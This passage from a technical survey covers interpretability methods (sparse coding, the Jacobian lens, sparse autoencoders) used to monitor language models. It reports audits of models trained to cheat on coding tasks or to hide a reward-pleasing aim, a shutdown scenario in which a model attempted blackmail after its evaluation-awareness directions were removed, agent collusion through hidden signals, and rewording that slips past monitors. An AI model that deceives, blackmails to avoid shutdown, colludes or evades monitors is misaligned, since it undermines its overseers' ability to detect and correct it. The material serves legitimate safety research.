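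For real dictionaries, the guarantee covers far fewer than 33 active concepts. If the 100,000 directions were random, the most similar pair would have a cosine of about 0.1, and the guarantee would cover five. A list of human concepts is worse because it contains words with related meanings. Any pair with a cosine of one third or more limits the guarantee to a single active concept. Two near-synonyms with a cosine of 0.8, for example, reduce the bound to 1.125. A near-duplicate filter with a cutoff of 0.8, like the one Oesterling and colleagues used, is therefore far too loose to help.

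One pair of synonyms can spoil the guarantee for a dictionary of 100,000 atoms, and Tropp offers two finer measures. One of them, cumulative coherence μ₁(m), is the largest total overlap between one atom and any m others. Recovery of k active atoms is certain if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. This helps when each atom has only a few, moderately similar neighbours. In Tropp's example, neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.2, the next ones 0.04, and so on. The ordinary bound guarantees recovery for up to two active atoms, while cumulative coherence guarantees it for any finite number. Cumulative coherence doesn't help with a pair at 0.8, because the sum is then at least 1.6 for k = 2.

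The exact recovery condition is more specific still because it applies to a particular set of active atoms. Each inactive atom is approximated as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the active ones, and the absolute weights are added up. If the total is below one for every inactive atom, both pursuit methods recover any code that uses this active set. When "fiction" is active alone, "deception" has a total of 0.6 and passes. A synonym pair with a similarity of 0.8 may be harmless too, if only one of the two is active and the other active atoms add less than 0.2 to the total. A monitor can't check this condition in advance because the active atoms are unknown.

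### Beyond the worst case

These guarantees have to hold for every set of weights, including the rare ones for which all the overlaps add up in the most harmful way. Bruckstein and colleagues tested both methods on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, with 100 random codes for each number of active atoms. The dictionary's coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only one active atom, but both methods recovered the correct code with up to 26 active atoms.

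*Sparse approximation and recovery by greedy algorithms* (Livshits and Temlyakov) supports the experiment with a proof that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers random codes with K active atoms with high probability, in only slightly more than K steps. The proof assumes random codes, but the concepts in a text are not a random selection. Deception and fiction may occur together more often than by chance, and an attacker can choose which concepts to combine.

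The restricted isometry property gives a guarantee for all sparse codes without relying on the single most similar pair. A dictionary D has this property at level s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s nonzero weights. In other words, no small group of atoms nearly cancels out. If this holds for s = 2k with δ below one, two different codes with k active atoms can never produce the same activation, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero weights and D can't reduce it to zero.

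*Sparse Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under RIP* (Zhang, 2010) proves that, under a condition of this kind, orthogonal matching pursuit recovers sparse codes stably, even with noise. For suitable random dictionaries, this guarantee needs the number of dimensions to grow only in proportion to k times the logarithm of the number of atoms, whereas the coherence guarantee needs it to grow with k².

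Near-synonyms remain a problem, though. For two atoms with a cosine of 0.8, the code with weights 1 and −1 has a squared length of 2, but the resulting vector has a squared length of only 0.4. So δ is at least 0.8, which is too high for the usual theorems. Restricted isometry explains why random dictionaries work so much better than their coherence suggests, but a list with synonyms isn't a random dictionary. There is also no practical way to compute δ for a large dictionary, whereas computing μ only requires comparing all the pairs.

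Noise weakens the guarantees further. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that finding sparse codes is in general unstable when there is noise, and establish that sparsity and low coherence together can make it stable. For orthogonal matching pursuit, the bound given by Bruckstein and colleagues becomes

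k < ½ (1 + 1/μ) − ε / (μ · m)

where ε is the length of the noise vector and m is the smallest absolute weight among the active atoms. With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and m = 1, the guarantee falls from five active atoms to three. If the weakest concept has a weight of 0.4, it covers none. Faint concepts are the first to lose protection, which is bad news for a monitor looking for a brief hint of deception in a long story.

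For the guarantee to cover even one active atom, the noise's length must be less than half the smallest weight. Language model activations don't come close to meeting this condition. For example, the Jacobian lens's sparse combinations leave at least 90% of the variance unexplained, so the remainder is about three times as long as the part they explain. The worst case is again too pessimistic, because noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions puts only about 1/64 of its length on any one atom. But some of the remainder may consist of concepts missing from the dictionary, which don't behave like random noise.

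### Autoencoders that use matching pursuit

A standard sparse autoencoder computes which atoms are active in a single pass, by multiplying the activation by a matrix and then applying a simple rule that sets most of the results to zero. If "fiction" and "deception" overlap, the presence of fiction should reduce the evidence for deception, but a single pass has no step that does this. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* argues that such autoencoders therefore favour dictionaries of nearly perpendicular atoms, whether or not the concepts themselves are.

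Its proposed alternative, MP-SAE, replaces the single pass with plain matching pursuit and learns the dictionary at the same time. After MP-SAE selects "fiction", it subtracts fiction's contribution before it considers "deception". In an experiment on handwritten digits, it learned a dictionary with higher cumulative coherence than those of four standard autoencoders, yet the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. The lower overlap is partly a direct result of the algorithm, since a near-duplicate of the last atom selected has a dot product close to zero with what remains.

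Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested whether this helps with related concepts. They built artificial data from 20 known concepts in a two-level tree, in which 3 of the 11 parent concepts had 3 children each. Parents and children were perpendicular, and they varied the similarity between concepts on the same level across experiments. When that similarity was low, two standard autoencoders learned child atoms that pointed partly towards the parent. A third autoencoder, Matryoshka, which is designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but gave siblings a negative similarity that the real concepts didn't have. MP-SAE got both kinds of relation right at low and moderate similarity. At high similarity it failed too, and in the most extreme cases it preserved only the separation between levels.

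On four image models, MP-SAE also rebuilt the activations more accurately than the standard autoencoders with the same number of active atoms, but that doesn't show that its atoms are the right concepts. Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a way to test assumptions about how models represent concepts, rather than as a superior autoencoder, and they include only preliminary results for language.

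The missing refit is a weakness for a monitor. Suppose an activation contains fiction with weight 1 and deception with weight 0.8, and the cosine between the two concepts is 0.6. Plain matching pursuit selects fiction first, with an inflated weight of 1.48, and then gives deception a weight of only 0.51. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.6 would miss the deception. Refitting the two weights together would restore them to 1 and 0.8. In general, when two concepts have cosine μ, the second one selected keeps only a fraction 1 − μ² of its weight, which is less than a tenth at a cosine of 0.95.

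### New combinations of known concepts

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines which way of reading a dictionary still works when familiar concepts occur in unfamiliar combinations. This matters for monitoring because nobody can collect training examples of every combination. For instance, a probe trained on deception only in business emails may later need to detect it in medical advice.

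They mainly argue that a concept can be present as a direction even if a linear probe can't read it. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, they calculate that sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096. Both figures are rough, because they come from formulas with unknown constants that the calculation sets to one. In their simulations, the constant for sparse recovery was closer to two, which would mean about 1,840 dimensions. A probe also does better on typical activations than the 20,000 figure suggests. If 100 random directions in 4,096 dimensions are active with weight 1, their combined interference with another direction has a standard deviation of only 0.16.

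The main experiments used artificial activations, so that the correct code was known. Each activation combined a few concepts, with weights between 0 and 1, from a random dictionary with more concepts than dimensions. The task was to tell whether the first concept had a weight above 0.5. This concept occurred only with concepts from one half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the other half in the test data. A probe that relied partly on the accompanying concepts could therefore do well in training but would do worse on the test data.

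The researchers compared FISTA, an algorithm that computes a new sparse code for each activation, with linear probes and several sparse autoencoders. FISTA starts with all weights at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the rebuilding error and shrinks them slightly, so that small ones become zero. Unlike a pursuit algorithm, it can drop an atom it included earlier. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained the same kind of simple classifier on the output of every method.

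With the correct dictionary, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. One setting had 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, with 10 active. The coherence guarantee can cover at most five active concepts there, so recovery again worked well beyond the guarantee. When FISTA also had to learn the dictionary, it reached 88% in that setting. The probe reached 68%, and the autoencoders did worse than the probe.

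This advantage depends on having a good dictionary. With 10,000 concepts, the weights that FISTA found with its learned dictionary correlated at only about 0.3 with the true ones, and the probe was more accurate. Using FISTA with the autoencoders' dictionaries brought little improvement, so those dictionaries were the main reason for the autoencoders' poor results. The title's advice to stop probing is therefore too strong for large dictionaries, unless someone already has the right directions. A human-chosen dictionary might supply some of them, but the experiments didn't test directions that are only approximately right. The random dictionaries also had no deliberate near-synonyms, so the results are weak evidence about pairs like deception and fiction.

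On real activations, the differences were small. The researchers used eight text classification datasets, covering topics such as people's occupations and the sentiment of product reviews. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, FISTA with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8%, the probe 95.6% and a standard autoencoder 94.6%. In the even smaller Pythia-70M, FISTA reached 92.4%, while the probe and the autoencoder both reached 92.2%. These tests used familiar kinds of text because no public benchmark holds back particular combinations of concepts. It is still unknown whether sparse coding helps a monitor with new combinations in a real language model.

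It would also take a lot of computation. The Gemma test used 16,384 atoms and 200 rounds of adjustment for each activation. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so this takes about 15 billion multiplications per token, roughly six times as many as running the model itself. Orthogonal matching pursuit with ten active atoms would take about 0.4 billion multiplications to compare the atoms with the remainder, plus a little for the refits, while a probe takes 2,304.

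## The model's own vocabulary as a fixed dictionary

Someone has to think of each concept in a human-chosen dictionary and gather example texts for it. A language model already has a long list of names, the tokens it can write, and the Jacobian lens computes a direction for each token at every layer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

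### From a middle layer to a word

The unembedding matrix W_U is a fixed matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. Each token's row in W_U already gives it a direction at the last layer. These rows work less well in the middle of the model, because later layers may move a concept from one direction to another.

The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how the later layers respond to a small change. A slight change in the activation h at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at position t and at later positions. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, so a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect. Each entry in the matrix is the amount that one number in the final activation changes per unit of change in one number of h.

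The Jacobian depends on the prompt. In a question about legs, a stronger "spider" signal might make the model more likely to write "eight", while in a story it might lead to "web". Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over 1,000 short texts, over all positions t in each text, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Effects specific to one context should mostly average out, leaving the effect that an activation tends to have on the model's words, now or later. Each token's row in the product W_U J_ℓ is its direction at layer ℓ.

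In a two-dimensional example, let "poison" have the direction (1, 0) at the last layer and "recipe" the direction (0, 1). Suppose the average Jacobian from some middle layer has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), so the later layers swap the two coordinates and double one of them. The directions at the middle layer are then

v(poison) = (1, 0) · J = (0, 2)

v(recipe) = (0, 1) · J = (1, 0)

An activation of (1, 3) scores 6 for "poison" and 1 for "recipe". If we applied the last layer's directions to it without the correction, the scores would be 1 and 3, and "recipe" would come out on top. (The real lens also normalises the activation before the final multiplication.)

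Computing J_ℓ takes many backward passes, but it only has to be done once per model. After that, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer and the usual multiplication by W_U.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers had two older ways to turn a middle layer into words.

| Lens | Map from a middle layer to the last | Where the map comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
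| Logit lens | None | Nothing to compute | Noisy except in later layers |
| Tuned lens | A matrix plus a constant | Training to predict the model's output | Often skips to the final answer |
| Jacobian lens | The average Jacobian | Derivatives averaged over sample texts | Noisy in about the first third of the layers |

The differences matter most when the model works something out in steps. For one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it gave only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and ranked "Mars" lower.

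*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) contains responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, attributes the tuned lens's behaviour to its training. The lens learns which final activations usually follow a given middle one, so it picks up everything the later layers will compute. A derivative describes a change too small to trigger that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

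Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens recovered the steps best in all six, by a modest margin over the logit lens in two sets and a large one in the other four. Ten sample texts were enough for it to outperform the other two lenses. However, the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. This matters little for monitoring, because a monitor can read the next token from the output.

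### A short list of words

A monitor can use the token directions to rank all the tokens by score, or to track the score of a single token such as "fake". It can also treat the directions as a dictionary D and decompose the activation as x = Dz + r, where z has at most about 25 non-zero weights, all positive, and r is the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues find these weights with a pursuit algorithm. They use the name "J-space" for the set of vectors that such a weighted sum can reproduce exactly.

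Without a limit on the number of atoms, some combination of tokens could rebuild almost any activation, even if the words had nothing to do with it. To choose the limit, the researchers added atoms one at a time and compared the improvement with that from random directions. In the middle layers, token directions stopped doing better than random ones after a median of about 25 atoms. In the first third of the model, that number was close to zero.

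Dehaene and colleagues suspect that the technique's count of 25 words overstates the number of separate ideas, because several tokens often describe facets of one object or scene. An experiment with word lists supports this. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read ranked among the top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any given layer. But when it read 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared in the readings after only the first few words, including words it hadn't reached yet. After "shark" alone, the readings included "whale" and "submarine".

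A word can therefore appear in the reading when only something related is active, so a monitor watching for "submarine" would raise a false alarm here. The sparse-recovery guarantees are unlikely to help, because a full vocabulary contains many near-synonyms and spelling variants.

### A small part with a large effect

The token directions explain at most 10% of an activation's variance, not counting what the same number of random directions would explain. To find out how much this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues computed vectors for individual concepts without using the lens. The vector for "rugby", for example, would be the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about rugby", minus the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a sparse combination of 16 token directions and a remainder. The token part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the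 vector's variance.

In one experiment, the model selected an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers replaced this item with another in the activations at every token position. They made the replacement in three ways, using the token directions, the token part of the concept vectors, and the rest of those vectors, and scaled all the changes to the same size. A second experiment used two-step questions, such as how many legs there are on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output.

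| Directions swapped | New item among the top five answers | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| Token part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the concept's vector | 5% | 28% |

Even the small effects of the rest depended on the token directions. When the researchers held the relevant token readings at their original values, the 5% fell to zero and the 28% fell to 6%.

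The naming result is less surprising given that the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The two-step result is better evidence that these directions carry reasoning, because the model never writes the intermediate concept. The token part was also larger in the two-step case, at roughly 10–15% of the variance. Neither result means that the other 90% or so of an activation is unused.

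Gurnee and colleagues found several tasks that depend on the representations these token readings pick up. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readings. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters, although no numbers appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked for the line's length, the numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

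They also removed the ten strongest token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy fell to nearly zero on two-step questions but barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification.

Misbehaviour could work like line breaking, which is a concern for safety. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training might reinforce a bad behaviour so often that it becomes automatic and no longer passes through the token directions. They don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring on its own.

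A probe might still detect such behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers built a probe for the past tense and removed its token part. Past-tense sentences raised the probe's score by six standard deviations, while the token "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The information was therefore easy to read with a labelled direction, but someone first had to decide to look for tense.

### Hand-picked words in safety audits

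Users of the token dictionary don't have to find directions, but someone still has to decide which words matter. Gurnee and colleagues did this by hand in several audits.

One audit used four versions of a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks: a clean baseline, a version fine-tuned on documents describing ways to cheat, that version after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and the result of further safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the auditors counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" reached the top ten at the start of the reply. The baseline had essentially none. The words were already common after fine-tuning on the documents, increased with reinforcement learning, and decreased, but didn't vanish, with safety training.

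These words may reflect a disposition to deceive. But they appeared before the model had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect the vocabulary of documents about cheating. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this result and suspects that this type of misalignment is easy to detect. Both the signal and the misalignment that remained after safety training were limited to coding prompts.

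Another audit examined a model trained to please the reward models that score its answers, and to hide this aim from users. The auditors looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 readings. Both words appeared consistently, even when a user asked for 17 times 23, and never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden aim. The logit lens found neither word. Nanda considers this much stronger evidence, because earlier audits of the same model had taken many researchers a lot of work. But training a model so heavily on one aim may make that aim unusually easy to detect.

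The audit with the clearest consequences used a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. "Leverage" appeared in the readings as the model read about the affair, before it had written anything. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that the model recognised that the scenario was staged. The researchers then deleted the directions for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional" from the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

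In most runs, then, the model refused even without these directions. Nanda also notes that deleting the directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "test" in its reasoning, and writing them may itself affect what it does next. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of an unstated belief from the effect of writing it down.

Some discoveries were made without a list. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, the model ignored them without explanation, and the lens readings included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Apparently the model had taken the results for a prompt injection (instructions or false content planted to manipulate it). Nanda says this explanation would not have come to mind on a first reading of the transcript. He regards the lens as a good source of hypotheses, which researchers must then confirm with other methods.

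An AI investigator can read the lists too. The researchers gave an investigator 18 claims about a model's reasoning in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. On a transcript about reward hacking, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the autoencoders. The answer key was based on the autoencoders' descriptions, so the comparison favours the autoencoders.

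### Word lists tested against labels

Monitoring requires a list of words that works on new cases, whereas an audit can find telling words after the fact. As a first attempt, Gurnee and colleagues scored evaluation awareness by averaging the readings for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. On transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, this score had an AUROC of 0.853. But the labels came from natural language autoencoders, which read the same activations, so the score and the labels could contain the same errors.

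In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to label its own evaluation awareness by putting the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol's rate fell below 1% on every dataset reported. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using methods built on the original model.

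They tried 22 ways of scoring word lists with the Jacobian lens. The table gives the AUROC of two of them just before the model began to reason, the position where the lens did best.

| Test data | Readout labelled "Anthropic" | Best of the 22 |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
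| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The best readout is the score of a list of evaluation words minus the score of a list of deployment words. Its median of 0.717 is probably optimistic, because Donnelly and colleagues picked it from 22 candidates by its results on the same data. BBH also contains a shortcut, because the first word of each prompt predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.657. The alternatives weren't better. The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.661, and the best version of a model trained to answer questions about activations had a median of 0.632.

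The labels are narrower than the term "evaluation awareness" implies. The symbol was common on exam-like questions, appearing on 99.7% of those in the MMLU knowledge test, but rare on harmful requests. It tended to appear where the original model remarked on a test question, and slightly less often where that model suspected someone's intentions. A list with words such as "fictional" may detect suspicion of a staged scenario better than recognition of an exam. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it may also detect ordinary fiction. In their experiments, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly when Claude was simply playing a character.

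Lists of collusion words gave even more varied results. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) used a benchmark in which four AI agents work together on a task. In some runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to work against the task. The benchmark has a core set of scenarios, a transfer set in which agents have different roles, and a card game in which one agent hides signals in table talk. The table shows mean AUROC over four open models.

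| Method | Core | Transfer | Hidden signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on labelled core runs | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| List of collusion words | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT (no labels or list) | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |

Scores varied widely around these averages. On the core scenarios, the same type of word-list score reached 0.984 in Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.395 in GPT-OSS-20B, which is worse than guessing. An operator who validates a list on one model can't assume it will work on another.

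Suspicious words also appear in the readings of honest agents. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 of 100 colluding agents had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readings before they replied, as did 33 of the same 100 agents when given honest instructions. Words for remorse separated the two conditions best, appearing in the readings of 51 colluding agents and only 3 honest ones.

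J-PACT does not require anyone to choose words. It computes a sparse code for each agent and measures how much more strongly two agents share each word with each other than with the other agents. If a word takes up 9% of one agent's code and 4% of another's, the pair's shared value is the geometric mean, √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. If the same calculation between these two agents and the others averages 0.01, the contrast is 0.05. J-PACT averages these contrasts over words, layers and turns, and the highest-scoring pair determines the run's score.

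The method assumes that honest agents have no special reason to share concepts. It performed barely better than chance in the transfer scenarios, where two reviewers may naturally use the same concepts. Each agent also had only one turn in those scenarios, and J-PACT improves with more turns.

### Replications and repairs

Nanda and two students computed a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short texts and reproduced several of the Claude experiments. They also noticed that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared at ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might or might not belong to a poem. Preliminary tests suggest that these tokens help the model resolve the ambiguity. Most English tokens are less specific, so the concepts a monitor can read depend partly on how the developer divided text into tokens.

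An attempt to show the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2, a family of much smaller models from 2019, failed. The logit lens predicted the next token better at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This alone is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, which is also the worst next-token predictor in Claude. Its worse performance at predicting words up to five positions ahead is more of a problem, because it is supposed to capture what a model may say later. However, the test didn't check whether the Jacobian lens recovers hidden intermediate steps, which is its main use in monitoring, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

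Even in large models, the lens gives little useful information about the early layers. Its readings from the first third of Claude are mostly noise, either because nothing there is ready to be put into words or because the lens can't find it. To investigate, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the readings become meaningful. It doesn't rule out earlier content that the lens misses.

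Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in the sample texts have very noisy derivatives, which distort the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. It also computes the derivatives differently and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so a monitor can use it in place of the original, but it adds no new names to the dictionary. In their tests, it found intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

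### Concepts longer than one token

"Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the Jacobian lens can offer only the fragment "black". For "photosynthesis" it gives "phot". Gurnee and colleagues developed the template lens for such words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. If μ_w is the average activation at the end of the passages for word w, the word's direction is

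t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the average over the passages for all words, Σ describes how the activation's dimensions vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This is the difference of means used for human-chosen dictionaries, corrected for correlations between dimensions.

The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens became much worse as words got longer. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping only the first fragments of the names did not. However, someone again has to list the words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the final answer.

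Even when the readings are complete words, they form a list without the grammar that would show how the words relate. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, Claude's readings included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". These reflected concern for the user, but a monitor that counted danger words could mistake them for a sign of harmful intent. The words alone don't show who is in danger or what the model intends to do about it.

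The oracle lens produces short phrases instead. One auxiliary model is trained to convert phrases into template directions, and another to propose phrases whose directions, added together with non-negative weights, rebuild as much of the activation as possible. In the email test, its phrases included "blackmail him by revealing", which is much easier to interpret than "black". On new text from Claude Haiku 4.5, ten phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that makes the figure hard to compare with the Jacobian lens's 10%. Because the operator has to train two additional models, the oracle lens loses most of the Jacobian lens's savings in compute.

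## Learned dictionaries: sparse autoencoders

Unlike the dictionaries described so far, a learned dictionary gets its names only after training. The idea comes from vision research. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted a dictionary to natural images, requiring that a few atoms be enough to rebuild any part of an image. The atoms turned out to resemble the patterns that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to.

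Classical methods of this kind search for a new sparse code for every input, which is too slow for the hundreds of millions of activations in a typical training set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that computes the code in one pass.

### One forward pass

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into one score per atom, and an activation rule σ sets most of the scores to zero:

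a = W_enc x + b_enc

z = σ(a)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the remaining weights:

x̂ = Dz + b_dec

Here b_enc and b_dec are constants learned in training, and the remainder is r = x − x̂. The simplest activation rule is ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero.

This example uses the four-atom dictionary from earlier, with chemistry (1, 0, 0), secrecy (0, 1, 0), medicine (0, 0, 1) and poison (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and sets the constants to zero. The encoder has the rows below and receives the activation (3, 2.2, 0.6).

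| Atom | Encoder row | Score | Weight after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| chemistry | (1, −1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| secrecy | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |
| medicine | (−0.5, 0, 1) | −0.9 | 0 |
| poison | (0, 1, 1) | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The decoder then computes

x̂ = 0.8·(1, 0, 0) + 2.8·(2/3, 2/3, 1/3) = (2.67, 1.87, 0.93)

The remainder holds 2.3% of the activation's squared length, compared with 1.4% for the best weights on the same two atoms. This encoder does worse on other activations. For pure secrecy, (0, 1, 0), it correctly gives secrecy a weight of 1 but also gives poison a weight of 1.

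Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.33 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.69. Counting the active atoms would be a more direct penalty, but a small change in a weight usually leaves the count the same, so gradient descent can't minimize it. The atoms must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every weight and doubling the length of every atom.

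*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical SAEs have between 16,384 and 262,144 atoms, with fewer than 1% active on any one input. Some atoms are never active, and Barez and colleagues report that these can make up 10–50% of a badly tuned dictionary.

### Activation rules

The penalty on weights also shrinks the weights of concepts that are clearly present. For a single atom with true weight w, the loss is (w − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = w − λ/2. Faint concepts therefore lose the largest share of their weight. With λ = 0.4, a weight of 3 becomes 2.8, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and any weight below 0.2 becomes 0.

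TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage by controlling which scores stay nonzero instead of penalising their size. The table shows each rule applied to the scores from the example.

| Rule | Weight from score aᵢ | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(aᵢ, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0, 2.8) |
| TopK with k = 1 | aᵢ if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | (0, 0, 0, 2.8) |
| JumpReLU with θᵢ = 0.5 | aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0 | (0.8, 0, 0, 2.8) |

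JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θᵢ for each atom. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of activations, so complicated activations can have more active atoms than simple ones. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead, because otherwise the active atoms for one user's text would depend on which other texts were in the batch.

With TopK, an atom can drop out of the code because other atoms score higher, even if its own score hasn't changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that atoms that looked interpretable on their strongest examples could disappear when the text was reworded without changing its meaning. The failures were concentrated in rare atoms and could be predicted from how close an atom's score was to the cutoff. This weakness matters for monitoring because harmful concepts are often rare, and rewording a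 request is one of the easiest ways to try to evade a monitor.

### How atoms get their names

Training produces atoms identified only by number. To name one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. Given only this description and some new texts, a language model then predicts where the atom will be active. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 for single neurons.

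Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to early SAEs. For the first five atoms in one dictionary, the correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The lowest-scoring description, "actions performed by a subject or object", fits almost any sentence. SAE atoms still scored better on average than single neurons, but the advantage was minimal in the model's final layer.

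Newer tests are stricter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the model that writes a description weak and medium activations as well as the strongest ones, and uses a different model to test the description. The test also includes texts where the atom is inactive but a similar atom is active. The description "crime" may be enough to distinguish texts that activate a fraud atom from random texts, but it will probably fail on texts about burglary.

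The images that activate an atom most strongly can be misleading. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid et al., 2026) describes an atom for unusually pale tissue in microscope images that may be most active on empty slides. The paper measures how well labels predict an atom's activity using F1, which combines precision and recall. At the best settings, labels for SAE atoms scored about 70% on tissue images and 71% on satellite images, compared with 50% for guessing.

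The same method did much better on directions from linear probes for known facial attributes. Its labels scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% scored by the attributes' true names. The comparison is rough because the images were different, but it suggests that the low scores are partly due to the atoms and not only to the labelling.

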